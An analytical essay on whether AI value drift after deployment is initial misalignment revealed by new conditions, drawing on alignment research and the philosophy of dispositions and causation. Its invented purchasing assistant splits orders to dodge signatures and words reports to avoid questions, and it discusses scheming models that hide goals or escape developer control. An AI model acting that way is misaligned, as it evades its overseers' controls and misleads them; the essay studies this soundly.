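# Whether AI value drift after deployment is initial misalignment revealed by new conditions

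## The argument and the background it needs

Value drift is a lasting change in an AI system's values after deployment that its developers did not intend. Deployment is the period in which a trained system does real work, for users or for its developer. Some researchers treat drift as a separate hazard that arises because a system keeps learning after testing ends. Another possible explanation is that training left a flaw in the system that the tests missed and new conditions brought out. The initial-misalignment argument is that all value drift is misalignment of this kind, present from the start. A further conclusion, the redundancy claim, is that developers who align a system well before release need no separate safeguards against drift.

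An invented case shows what is in dispute. A company puts an assistant in charge of its purchasing. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text, including commands to other software. Before release, the developer tested the model for honesty, following instructions and asking permission, and it passed. The company lets the assistant keep notes, which it writes at the end of each session and reads at the start of the next. In the second week, it records that orders stall when managers are on leave. In the fifth, it records that two small orders need no signature, while one large order does. By the end of the third month, it routinely splits orders and words its reports so that nobody asks why. It now favours fast purchasing over the company's controls, a priority the developer never gave it. Nobody tampered with the notes, and the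 model has not changed since it passed the tests.

Suppose an engineer gives the three months of notes to a fresh copy of the model, and the copy splits orders too. She then deletes the notes from the original, and it goes back to asking for signatures. The fresh copy's behaviour suggests that the tendency was in the model on release day and needed only notes like these to appear. The original's recovery suggests that the notes made the difference, and both observations hold for the same model.

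### What can change after release

A language model computes its output from its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, many billions in a large model, that training adjusts until the outputs suit the developer. The context is the text the model is currently processing: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation, the results of any tools, and any notes the surrounding software has fetched. The model uses the weights and context to compute a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the process. When the session ends, the software discards the context, leaving the weights unchanged.

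Persistent memory is information, sometimes just a text file, that a system writes in one session and reads in later ones. These notes affect the model only when software copies them into its context. Online training uses data from deployment to change the model's weights. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025), an essay on language models as a route to artificial general intelligence, describes three techniques that could give an agent a memory. Software can summarise a long task so that it fits in the context, or search a store of past inputs and outputs for relevant ones. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to add new information or skills to its weights.

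How long an adaptation lasts depends on where the system keeps it. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, use this to sort systems that learn during use. A frozen system carries nothing from one query to the next. In-context learning lasts for a session, and an external store carries information across sessions while the weights stay fixed. Parameter-based learning changes the weights or the structure of the agent around them. In-context learning and memory features are already widely used, while automatic weight changes after release are still mainly a research topic. They exclude new versions from the developer and fine-tuning that a user deliberately starts, because neither is a continuous, automatic response to experience.

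They also give the process a simple formal description. Let z(s,t) be the system's internal state after turn t of session s. The state may include earlier inputs and outputs, memories and weights. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution, p(· | z(s,t), x), so the answer depends on both the state and the input. An update mechanism then produces the next state from the input, the output and the environment's feedback. In a frozen system, the state stays at its starting value, z(0,0), so the distribution depends only on x. The purchasing assistant's state changes as its notes grow, so the same request can get different answers in the first and third months. Its outputs also affect its later inputs, because people react to what it does and it chooses which tools to call.

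Developers have usually trained a model, frozen it, tested it and then released it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to illustrate how learning during use merges training and deployment into one continuing process. An article in Lawfare raises the possibility that training during a user's deployment brings back biases or behaviours that the developer had removed. This would fit the initial-misalignment argument, since it would suggest that the removal was never complete.

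Copies of a model can share a store too, so a change in one copy can spread to the others. According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, AI companies had not explicitly discussed this risk for particular releases, except in Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model.

### Values, alignment and drift

Here, a system's values are what it consistently favours in its choices across situations. Having values in this sense does not imply that the system is conscious. A system is aligned when its values match those its developers meant it to have, and misaligned otherwise.

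Some of what a system learns has no bearing on its values. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do under various conditions, such as how honest it is or which requests it refuses. They treat factual knowledge, such as a customer's billing record, as separate from both. Learning that managers are away in August adds to the purchasing assistant's factual knowledge, whereas developing a settled preference for speed over permission changes its values.

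The change must also last. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a similar condition for learning in general, since an agent can change its memory store, retrieve a record or score better on a single task without any lasting change in its later behaviour. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between memory drift, the gradual departure of stored knowledge from the truth, and goal drift, a shift in behaviour away from the original instructions because biases have built up in memory. Goal drift in that sense is close to value drift but wider. For example, an agent that loses track of an instruction because a summary dropped it may still have the same values.

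There is good evidence that stored notes can change an agent's behaviour where they should not. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 105 scenarios from seven professional domains. The biased memories contained preferences tied to personality, such as impatience or concern about cost, that did not apply to the tasks. When the models called software tools, they chose degraded settings at a rate of 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones. All eight models showed the effect, and neither prompt instructions nor relevance filters removed it completely. Applying a preference to the wrong task falls short of value drift as defined above. The benchmark also supplied the biased memories, so the result does not show how often an agent's own notes would develop such a bias over months of ordinary work.

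A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives later. Three months of the assistant's own notes would probably create one, since its training is unlikely to have contained anything quite like them. The shift is gradual, and the assistant produces much of it.

### The argument step by step

The argument has no standard statement, and nobody appears to have defended the whole of it in print. The version below combines parts that various writers assert. In it, a "trained disposition" is a tendency, left by training, to respond in a certain way to certain inputs. The "input history" is everything a deployed system has received so far, including prompts, tool results, stored notes and messages from other systems.

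1. A system's trained dispositions and its input history together fix every later change in its behaviour.
2. If the result is bad, the dispositions were faulty from the start.
3. Competent pursuit of an unintended goal under new inputs, by a system that behaved as its developers intended in training, is goal misgeneralization.
4. So value drift is initial misalignment that new conditions have revealed.
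5. So good initial alignment makes separate safeguards against drift unnecessary.

Step 1 is plausible because of how these systems work. On release day the purchasing assistant had no habit of splitting orders, but it had a tendency to form that habit after reading certain notes, and it had that tendency during every test. A tendency to acquire or lose another tendency under certain conditions is a second-order disposition, and the argument includes such dispositions among those a system has when training ends.

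Fixed weights can also support the opposite conclusion. *Agent Drift* (2026), a preprint on groups of language-model agents that interact over long periods, notes that drift occurs without retraining and takes this as a sign that the failure originates in the context and the sampling of outputs, not in the weights. A defender of step 1 can reply that context affects a model only in the ways its weights allow, so a model with different weights might have read the same notes and kept asking for signatures.

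Step 2 uses this causal claim to judge the system as it was at release. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* makes a similar judgement. It distinguishes alignment that is meant to survive the system's own reflection on its values from "unreflective" alignment, which is not. Most current methods, on this account, aim for the unreflective sort. They make a model friendly far more often, but they offer no assurance about where it would end up if it thought about its values at length. The post calls the likely default "suboptimality misalignment", which roughly means that the system behaves well only because it has not yet worked out what its own goals favour. The reasoning skills it needs for long tasks would also help it work that out.

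As an agent becomes more capable and thinks further about what it favours, an observer may see it care less and less about the target its developers had in mind. From the agent's standpoint, its goal hasn't changed and it is only getting better at what it was already doing. That second description fits an agent that held the unintended goal all along, but it fits less well if the agent had several loose priorities and its experience settled which of them would win.

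Step 3 gives the technical name. Chan (2026) makes the same connection in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk on models that keep learning during use. Chan says that such learning worsens distribution shift, including shifts the system itself causes, and that distribution shift leads to goal misgeneralization. Chan presents this as one of several sources of trouble, whereas the argument examined here works only if it covers every case of value drift.

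Step 4 rules out a system that starts out aligned and then drifts. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine that possibility in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*. Under their Alignment Drift Hypothesis, an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if those modifications select for alignment by fixed and unreliable measures. They imagine Agent-0, a research agent with long-term memory. Sometimes it thinks about moral philosophy and decides to revise its values. At other times it notices that its attitude to a subject such as democracy has changed, and cannot tell why. Developers correct only the drift they can detect, so the rest accumulates. If step 4 is right, the hypothesis is close to a contradiction, because an agent that would change in this way was never aligned.

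A reader's comment on the essay came close to this position. The reader thought it a mistake to assume that developers will start with an aligned system and need only keep later training from spoiling it. If the worry was bad behaviour from an agent that developers reward for completing tasks, the reader wrote, "that doesn't sound like drift to me". To the reader, it sounded like training on the wrong goal, which would unsurprisingly produce bad behaviour. However, the comment is about training by developers, and an agent that changes through its own notes is a harder case.

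Clymer and colleagues guess that their hypothesis will prove either inaccurate or unproblematic. In a small experiment, they found little drift in a LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters, while misalignment in gpt-4o-mini rose and then fell again. Neither result fit the hypothesis. They call the results inconclusive, and neither model is near today's frontier. The experiment is evidence about how often drift occurs, but the initial-misalignment argument is about how to classify drift, however rare it is.

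### The case for a separate problem

Herd argues that aligning the systems companies are likely to build does not ensure that they stay aligned. His reason is partly economic: a person who could not form new memories would struggle in most office jobs, however much they already knew, and he expects agents that learn on the job to have a similarly large advantage over agents that cannot. Such agents will store new beliefs, some of which will change how they apply their values. Herd thinks aligning the underlying language model still matters because it remains the agent's core, but this probably won't be enough to keep the agent aligned as it learns. Developers cannot easily block the learning that shifts alignment without also blocking learning that makes the agent useful.

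Herd acknowledged in 2025 that his evidence from existing systems was thin. Most of it was reports of chatbots claiming to be self-aware or making radical statements in long conversations with one another, and he had not tried to reproduce the behavior. His case rests mainly on how agents with memory would work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes more possible mechanisms. Developers may lose control over how a model generalizes from what it encounters in deployment, an agent may reason about its objectives and revise them, and goals may pass between copies through shared memory or online learning.

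A defender of the initial-misalignment argument can accept every one of these mechanisms and say that each works on dispositions that training left behind. But this reply puts a system that concealed an unwanted goal throughout its tests in the same class as one that acquired the goal in its third month of work. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) separates the two with a thought experiment about a pair of AI gardeners, Alpha and Beta, who look after gardens for owners with similar tastes. It distinguishes deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal, from goal drift. The paper treats the difference as fundamental and relates it to where information diverges in each failure, which matters for detecting them. An inspector who searched the purchasing assistant for a hidden plan to evade signatures on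 release day would have found nothing, because there was no plan yet.

### The step to safeguards

Steps 1 to 4 concern how to describe a change correctly, and step 5 adds a claim about what developers should do. Someone can accept the description and still reject the advice. To reach step 5, a defender has to add that developers can remove every such fault before release and can tell when they have succeeded. In the purchasing case, the developer tested the assistant and found nothing wrong, and calling the fault initial does not mean anyone could have noticed it sooner.

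*Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* shows that a diagnosis of initial weakness can lead to more safeguards during deployment. The post accepts that a system may have a weakness from the start that reflection would expose. It still favours unreflective alignment as the more promising approach, because alignment that survives reflection looks so hard to achieve. This approach requires continuing control, since developers must keep the system from the "forbidden thoughts" that would turn it against their aims.

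The reader who disputed the word "drift" came closer to step 5, hoping that better alignment methods could anticipate and correct for the weaknesses of present ones. That is a reason to improve training, but the reader did not propose giving up later checks. Chan suggests, as a question to the audience, that the right solution to continual learning could avoid the problems of keeping a model aligned. The same talk describes a difficulty specific to models that keep learning. If developers repeat the same tests throughout deployment, the model may adapt to them, making the results a poorer guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

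## The claim that training and inputs fix every later change

Step 1 of the argument holds that a system's trained dispositions and its input history together fix every later change in its behaviour. A variant of Pacchiardi and colleagues' formal description makes it easier to see what the claim includes. Number the inputs that reach the purchasing assistant from outside, such as managers' requests and suppliers' replies, as x(1), x(2) and so on. Let z(t) be the assistant's state after input t, which here means its weights and its stored notes. Then

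z(t) = U(z(t−1), x(t), e(t))

U is the update rule, which for the assistant covers both producing text and saving some of it as notes. The term e(t) stands for the random draws in the choice of each fragment of text. The starting state, z(0), consists of the trained weights, W, and an empty notes file. Substituting each state into the next gives

z(t) = F(W, U, x(1)…x(t), e(1)…e(t))

It is hard to imagine anything that would refute this claim. If a technician adds a line to the notes file, or a hardware fault changes a digit, a defender can count the event as one more input, like anything else that alters the system. The claim is therefore nearly true by definition and rules out very little, since it holds whether a system keeps its values for ten years or loses them in a week.

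Step 1 mentions training and inputs but not the update rule. If the company had set the software to delete notes after a week, the same model receiving the same requests might never have formed the habit of splitting orders. A defender can leave out the update rule by counting stored notes as inputs, as the definition of input history does. But then the input history includes the assistant's own notes, in which its new priority first took shape, so part of the change is being used to explain the change.

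### What randomness does to the claim

Suppose two copies of the assistant have the same weights and software and receive the same requests. In the fifth week, one happens to write that small orders need no signature, while the other writes that the finance office was slow to reply. Each reads its own note the next morning and acts on it, which affects what it writes next. By the third month, only one splits orders. Training and outside inputs were the same for both copies, so they did not fix the result.

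A defender could add the random draws to the list of causes. The list would then be complete, but it would contain something that is neither training nor input. The other repair is to weaken the claim, so that training, software and inputs fix only the probability of each later state. For systems of this kind the weaker claim is right. Suppose that three copies in a hundred would end up splitting orders after the same requests. That chance existed on release day, and a different model might have had a smaller one. But nothing in the training can explain why these three copies changed and the other 97 did not, because they all had the same training. (Whether a three per cent chance of going wrong makes a model misaligned from the start depends on what that phrase means.)

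An engineer who has recorded the random draws can, in principle, replay the whole three months and get the same notes, but the weights and requests alone would not be enough.

### Fixing a result and explaining it

Several causes can together fix a result without each of them explaining it. *Causal selection in context* (2025), a philosophy paper on how scientists decide which causes to cite, gives the example of a forest fire started by a dropped cigarette. The fire needed both the cigarette and oxygen, but people cite the cigarette as the cause. John Stuart Mill thought that science offers no basis for choosing one cause over another, and philosophers since have mostly agreed that the choice depends at least partly on what the person asking wants to know. Step 1 would be true whether trained dispositions explain a later change, like the cigarette, or are only a background condition for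 it, like the oxygen.

An invented example shows why a defender cannot settle the matter by measuring how much each cause contributed. A company can use model A or model B for its purchasing, and the notes in each deployment are either neutral or biased towards speed. The table gives the proportion of harmful decisions.

| | Neutral notes | Biased notes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 1% |
| Model B | 1% | 31% |

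Biased notes have no effect on model A, and model B is as safe as A when its notes are neutral. The extra 30 percentage points appear only when B reads biased notes. How much of the rise seems due to training depends on which change is made first. If we start from A with neutral notes and swap in B first, the swap adds nothing and biasing the notes then adds 30 points, so the whole rise seems due to the notes. If we bias the notes first, the whole rise seems due to the model. Averaging the two orders gives each cause 15 points, but this split is only a convention. Removing either cause removes all 30 points, so no share of the rise belongs to training alone.

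The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point about genes and environments in his 1974 article *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). In his example, if two men both lay bricks, an observer can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin argues that it makes no more sense to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, discuss the article as part of Lewontin's long dispute with biological determinism, the view that biology determines how people turn out.

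### Why the shares depend on the mix

Geneticists had an answer to this problem, which was to ask about variation across a population instead of about one individual. The technique is the analysis of variance, and Lewontin writes its basic equation as

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is one individual's score on some trait, and μ is the population's mean score. G is the average score of everyone with the same genes, and E is the average score of everyone in the same environment. GE is the part of the individual's deviation from μ that comes from the particular combination of genes and environment, and e covers random differences. Lewontin calls the equation tautological because GE and e include anything left over, so the two sides have to balance, and Step 1 is tautological in much the same way.

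The equation applies to the purchasing example if Y is the rate of harmful decisions in one deployment, the model replaces the genes, and the notes replace the environment. The shares below are calculated from the invented rates, assuming that biased notes are equally common with both models.

| Deployments using B | Deployments with biased notes | Variation due to model | Variation due to notes | Variation due to the combination |
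|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each model behaves the same way in every row, and only the mix of deployments changes. A developer whose customers all use B would find that the notes accounted for all the variation, while a regulator comparing the two models on equally biased notes would find that the choice of model did. Both calculations would be correct, but each is what Lewontin calls a local analysis, one that holds for a particular population at a particular time.

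The shares also poorly predict how much variation remains after someone removes one of its causes. When both models and both kinds of notes are equally common, the standard deviation of harm rates across deployments is about 13 percentage points. If every company switched to B, one source of variation would disappear, but the standard deviation would rise to 15. Lewontin describes the same effect when a researcher holds either the genes or the environment constant.

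Even when one cause accounts for a large share of the variation, changing the other can still have an effect. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation that goes with genetic differences. Lewontin notes that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0, the maximum, and still respond to a simple change in the environment, as treatable inborn errors of metabolism show. *Causal selection in context* describes one such disorder, phenylketonuria, in which a mutation stops the body from breaking down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food. The disorder can cause severe cognitive impairment, but the severity of symptoms depends closely on how much phenylalanine the person eats, and the main treatment is a restricted diet. Similarly, in the bottom row of the table, the choice of model accounts for all the variation, yet replacing the biased notes with neutral ones would bring every deployment down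 to 1%.

Lewontin prefers to study the norm of reaction, which gives the result of each combination of genes and environment. His example is data on fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures. A few genetic types survived poorly at all three, but most survived better at some temperatures than at others, and the ranking of the types changed with temperature. The table of harm rates for models A and B is also a norm of reaction, and it stays the same however many companies use each model.

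Researchers cannot produce such a table for complex human traits, because they cannot raise the same person in many environments. But they can run the same language model weights on as many sets of notes as they like. Dabas and colleagues ran a partial version of this test, and none of the models they tested resembled model A. Biased memories affected every model, but to different degrees, so both the memories and the choice of model mattered.

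Northcott, a philosopher, extends Lewontin's criticism and argues that the analysis of variance is unsuitable for measuring how strong a cause is. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples because they do not distinguish effects from measurable factors. This hides how hard it is to trace a difference between crop varieties or locations to the particular genes and conditions behind it. The purchasing example has the same weakness. "Model B" and "biased notes" are labels, and an engineer cannot tell from the 31% figure which feature of the weights or which sentence in the notes is at fault.

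### When the model shapes its own inputs

The assumption that biased notes are equally common with both models is also unrealistic, because the assistant writes its notes itself. Even its outside inputs depend partly on what it has done. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems that learn from rewards, argues that many such systems should keep learning after release. It models the environment as depending on the whole history of the interaction, so each action affects what the system is likely to observe later. Because training is finite, some of the resulting sequences will not have appeared in it.

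A defender may welcome this, because training can then influence the inputs as well as the responses to them. But other people influence the inputs too. Lewontin gives a case in which a gene affects skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the people they reject earn less. By the equation, economic success would be heritable, even though the gene lowers earnings only because employers discriminate. Similarly, suppose model B writes such confident reports that managers stop reading them, and it then records in its notes that nobody checks. An analysis of variance would attribute the later harm to the model, even though the managers could have prevented it by reading the reports.

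### Which cause makes the actual difference

Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, tries to answer Mill by giving scientists an objective reason to single out some causes. He starts with a difference within a definite population. A potential difference maker would alter the outcome if it varied. An actual difference maker does vary in that population, and its variation accounts for at least some of the difference. In one of his examples, a classic experiment on fruit flies, many factors could have affected eye colour, but only one gene varied among the flies, so that gene was the actual difference maker.

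Drift is a change over time, so the natural comparison is between the purchasing assistant in its first month and in its third. The notes differ between the two months, while the weights stay the same. By Waters's test, the notes are therefore the actual difference maker and the weights only a potential one. If the assistant also trained online, its weights would change between the two months, but the weights it had at release would still be common to both.

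A defender can choose another population. Suppose two assistants built on different models have read the same notes for three months, and only one splits orders. The weights vary between them but the notes do not, so the weights are the actual difference maker.

Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, raises this objection to Waters. He accepts that the facts determine which cause makes the difference once someone has chosen a population and an effect. But choosing a population also limits which causes can vary, so the choice partly determines which cause is identified, and it reflects the interests of whoever makes it. Waters's test therefore cannot prove that the notes are the real cause of drift. It does show that differences in training can explain why one assistant changed when another did not, but not why a single assistant behaved differently in its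 first and third months.

In 2010 James Woodward, whose theory of causation Waters uses, offered other ways to compare causes. One is stability, which is how well a causal relation holds up when background conditions change. This measure gives more support to a defender of the initial-misalignment description. Suppose a third model, C, ends up splitting orders whatever its notes contain. The link between its training and its later conduct is very stable, so an engineer who learns that the fault was there from the start knows most of what she needs to know. For model B, the link fails as soon as the notes are neutral. The description can therefore explain one case of drift well and another badly, and developers can find out which kind of case they have by varying the notes.

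Woodward also measures causes by their specificity. A cause is specific when many small differences in it produce correspondingly many differences in the effect. Waters attributes this property to DNA, because changes in its sequence alter the sequence of the resulting RNA in many particular ways. The assistant's notes also seem to be specific, since notes about impatience and notes about cost would probably lead to different bad habits. However, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causal specificity*, show that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its possible states. Whether notes or weights are the more specific cause therefore depends, again, on the mix of notes and weights likely to occur.

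*Causal selection in context* adds that what researchers want to explain depends partly on which causes they already know how to study. If this is true of AI research, developers whose best tools act on weights may tend to look for the source of drift in the weights.

### Why the reasoning does not stop at release

The reasoning behind step 1 applies just as well to the period before release. The trained weights have a history of their own:

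W = T(W₀, D, r)

W₀ is the untrained network, whose weights are usually random numbers. T is the training method, D is the data, and r stands for random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. An untrained network has second-order dispositions too, since it tends to acquire certain dispositions from certain data. If a fault that later inputs bring out was in the system all along, then all misalignment would already be present in the untrained network, and training would only reveal it.

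The same reasoning applies from any date after release. The assistant's state on day 50, together with the update rule, the later inputs and the later random draws, fixes its state on day 90. By that reasoning, a change on day 90 was already present on day 50, whether or not it was present on release day. The reasoning therefore gives no reason to trace the change to release instead of a later date.

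A defender might answer that an untrained network has no values that could be wrong, because it does not yet favour anything. This is reasonable, but on release day the purchasing assistant did not yet have its later priority either, only a tendency to acquire it. If such tendencies count as misalignment, the untrained network was also misaligned. Otherwise, the assistant may have been aligned when the company installed it.

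The best reply is that the developer has more control before release than after it. Before release, the developer chooses the data and the training method, runs the tests and can withhold the model. Afterwards, users and other systems supply most of the inputs. It therefore makes sense to trace drift back to the last point at which the developer could have prevented it. Medicine offers a respectable precedent. According to *Causal selection in context*, the philosopher Lauren Ross argues that what we select as a disease's cause depends on the practical goal of control. Once people have set that goal, it is a matter of fact which causes would let them achieve it.

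This is a good reason to pay attention to release, but it has nothing to do with step 1. Suppose two developers train identical models. One publishes the weights for anyone to download. The other keeps the weights on its own servers, reads the logs and can alter the model at any time. If the two models receive the same inputs under the same update rule, the formula for their later states is identical, even though the first developer lost control of its model at release and the second kept a great deal of control.

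In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines a deployed model that stays behind its developer's interface, "continually monitored and trained online". He asks when a system with unwanted goals would gain by hiding them. For most of his analysis, the important date is when training no longer threatens to change those goals, for example because the model has copied itself to a server its developer does not control. Deployment need not bring that date closer, because a developer can keep changing a deployed model's goals.

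*Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy*, an online essay, separates several things that people tend to conflate when they contrast training with deployment. A developer may keep updating a model's parameters after release, perhaps to deal with a distribution shift. Mistakes can be expensive during training, for example when a system is learning to operate a costly robot. Some models are not confined to a sandbox, a sealed test environment, even during training. Release may or may not end the developer's control over the model.

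Release is a clearer boundary when the developer ships a fixed model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an evaluation of such a model stays valid until the next discrete update, when evaluators can test it again. A model that learns while it serves users has no such intervals between updates.

Control is also divided between organisations. In the purchasing case, the developer controlled the weights but may have had no access to the assistant after the sale. The company decided to let the assistant keep notes, and it could have limited how long they lasted or opened the notes file at any time during those three months. If drift is traced to whatever a responsible party could have changed, it therefore has causes both before and after release. What each organisation owes as a result is partly a legal question.

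## What it means to call a system misaligned from the start

According to step 2 of the argument, if a later change is bad, the system's dispositions were faulty from the start. Whether this is true depends on what "aligned on release day" means, and it could mean at least four things.

A system has test alignment if it behaves well in the developer's tests. It has present alignment if the values now guiding it in ordinary use are the ones its developers intended. It has all-history alignment if it would behave well after every input history it could meet. It has revision alignment if it is disposed to revise its values in response to experience only in ways its developers intended. On release day, the purchasing assistant has test alignment and present alignment but lacks the other two.

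| Meaning | Verdict on release day | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test alignment | Aligned | It passed the tests for honesty, following instructions and asking permission |
| Present alignment | Aligned | It asks for signatures and has no plan to avoid them |
| All-history alignment | Misaligned | It would split orders after three months of certain notes |
| Revision alignment | Misaligned | It would turn notes about delays into a lasting priority that nobody intended |

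In the notation used earlier, test alignment requires good answers from p(· | z(0), x) for every input x in the tests. All-history alignment requires good answers from p(· | z(t), x) for every input x and every later state z(t) that the system could reach. Present alignment concerns values as well as answers, so a system that hid an unwanted goal could pass all its tests and still lack present alignment.

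Step 2 is true on the two broader meanings. If a system drifts and behaves badly, there was an input history after which it would behave badly, so it never had all-history alignment. If its own response to experience changes its values in an unintended way, it never had revision alignment. Step 2 can be false on the two narrower meanings, and the purchasing assistant is a counterexample.

The broader meanings also differ from each other. Suppose a strange prompt makes the assistant lie for one session, and it becomes honest again once the software discards the context. It lacks all-history alignment, but its values have not changed in any lasting way, so it may still have revision alignment. Online training is harder to classify because a training algorithm alters the weights, and the model need not revise anything itself. A defender of the argument can count such a change as a failure of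 revision alignment only by treating the algorithm as part of the system.

### Dispositions to acquire dispositions

The philosopher C. D. Broad explained second-order dispositions using the example of magnetizing iron. An unmagnetized iron nail does not attract iron filings, but it will after someone strokes it with a magnet. Before then, the nail lacks the first-order disposition to attract filings but has a second-order disposition to acquire it, while copper has neither disposition.

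Iron can be magnetized, unlike copper, but that doesn't make every iron nail a magnet. The difference exists before anyone brings a magnet near them, and it matters to an engineer choosing parts for a machine with strong magnetic fields. Similarly, a buyer comparing two models would want to know which was more likely to form a bad priority, without assuming that either already had one.

Dispositions can have even higher orders. Chemists can make a silky synthetic fibre from coal tar through a long series of reactions. If there are n steps, the tar has the fibre's properties only as dispositions of order n + 1. A defender who counts dispositions of every order as "present" has to count these too, although we learn very little about coal tar from them.

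People's characters change in similar ways. As Lewis (1997) notes in *Finkish Dispositions*, annoyances can make a man bad-tempered, and peace and quiet can soothe him again. A calm man who would become bad-tempered after a year of noisy neighbours is not bad-tempered now, though his friends might reasonably advise him against renting a flat next to them.

### The electro-fink

A natural definition of dispositions makes this distinction hard to maintain. On the "simple conditional analysis", an object is disposed to do something in a condition if and only if it would do it were that condition to arise. For example, a glass that would break if someone struck it is disposed to break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among those who endorsed the definition.

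In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the simple definition. A dead wire is connected to a machine, the electro-fink, which detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, so by the simple definition it is disposed to conduct when touched, which is what we normally mean by "live". But the wire is dead while nothing is touching it.

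Step 2 relies on a similar inference, that if the assistant would put speed before permission after three months of delays, it already has that priority. But the delays, like the touch in Martin's example, do more than give the assistant an occasion to show which it favours. They also supply the notes that lead it to favour speed. The split orders in the third month therefore cannot establish that the assistant had that priority in the first.

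Some philosophers object that a machine that acts instantly is too fantastic to prove anything. Lewis replies that the machine only needs to act quickly. A fast circuit-breaker, for instance, can cut off a current before enough has flowed to electrocute anyone.

The case against step 2 is easier to make for the assistant because it changes far more slowly. If an order stalls on release day, the assistant waits for the signature, so even under the simple definition it does not yet have a disposition to put speed first when an order stalls. It does already have a disposition to put speed first if it goes through three months of stalled orders and accumulates notes. How early the fault seems to appear therefore depends on how much experience the condition includes.

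*Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk 2010) describes a reversed version of Martin's machine, in which the wire is live and the machine cuts the power as soon as a conductor touches it. Lewis calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish straight away when put to the test, and he holds that the object has the disposition until then. If he is right, an assistant that respects the company's controls but would stop after months of delay really does value them until then, and it loses that value when it drifts.

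Lewis proposes a more complicated definition to deal with such cases. Roughly, an object is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it has some intrinsic property that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response, provided the object kept the property for long enough. An intrinsic property is one that the object has regardless of its surroundings. The dead wire would not conduct when touched if it stayed in its present state, so it does not count as live.

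An engineer can hold a language model's present state fixed by restoring the assistant to its release-day state before each request and stopping it from saving notes. She can then give it a thousand stalled orders, one at a time. If it splits them, the priority was already there at release. If it asks for a signature every time, that is evidence of present alignment, though a system that hid a goal and recognised the test might behave the same way.

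### Where the system ends

Some philosophers defend the simple definition by arguing that the wire does have the disposition. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek argues that the dead wire is disposed to conduct when touched because it is disposed to change when the machine acts on it. There could be other wires that the machine couldn't change. The surroundings also matter, because a match in his kitchen is disposed to light but an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not. We could also say that the wire and its surroundings together have the disposition, but Hájek notes that it would then no longer be a property of the wire itself.

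A defender of step 2 could use the same reasoning to say that the assistant was disposed to split orders after certain notes. But Hájek's position does not establish the rest of step 2. He accepts that the electro-fink refutes the simple definition of ordinary words such as "live" and "fragile", and he thinks that in the reverse case the wire is live even though it is not disposed to conduct when touched. So someone can agree with Hájek about the disposition and still deny that "misaligned" was the right word for the assistant on release day.

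Lewis answers this defence by comparing exact duplicates. An identical wire with no machine attached is plainly dead, so if dispositions are intrinsic, the wire attached to the machine must be dead too. Suppose a developer sells the same weights to two companies, and only one lets its assistant keep notes. If only that company's assistant is misaligned, its misalignment depends partly on the company's setting and not just on the weights. If both are misaligned, an assistant can count as misaligned even though it may never split an order.

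The dispute therefore depends on what counts as the system. It could be the weights alone, or it could also include the software that saves and fetches notes, the notes themselves, or even the managers and suppliers whose replies shape them. On release day the developer had only a model. The company assembled the assistant when it switched on the notes, so a fault in the larger system dates from installation at the earliest. If the system includes the notes, part of what produced the bad conduct in the third month did not exist at the start.

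Anyone who counts memory software as part of the system would also find it hard to exclude monitoring software. The philosopher Alexander Bird gives the example of a uranium pile large enough for a chain reaction, fitted with boron rods that absorb radiation and keep the reaction from running away. The uranium is disposed to chain-react, but the pile and rods together are not. Similarly, a model might be prone to drift while the larger system containing it was not, because that system included a monitor that deleted dangerous notes. Safeguards would then be part of what made the larger system aligned at the start, so its good initial alignment could not make them unnecessary.

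The comparison with the wire is imperfect because the electro-fink is a separate machine, whereas much of the assistant's susceptibility lies in its weights. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can have a disposition along with a built-in feature that would remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sungho Choi's example of an object that has the microstructure of a fragile glass, but also an intrinsic property that would destroy that microstructure if anyone struck the object. Choi argues that the object is not fragile.

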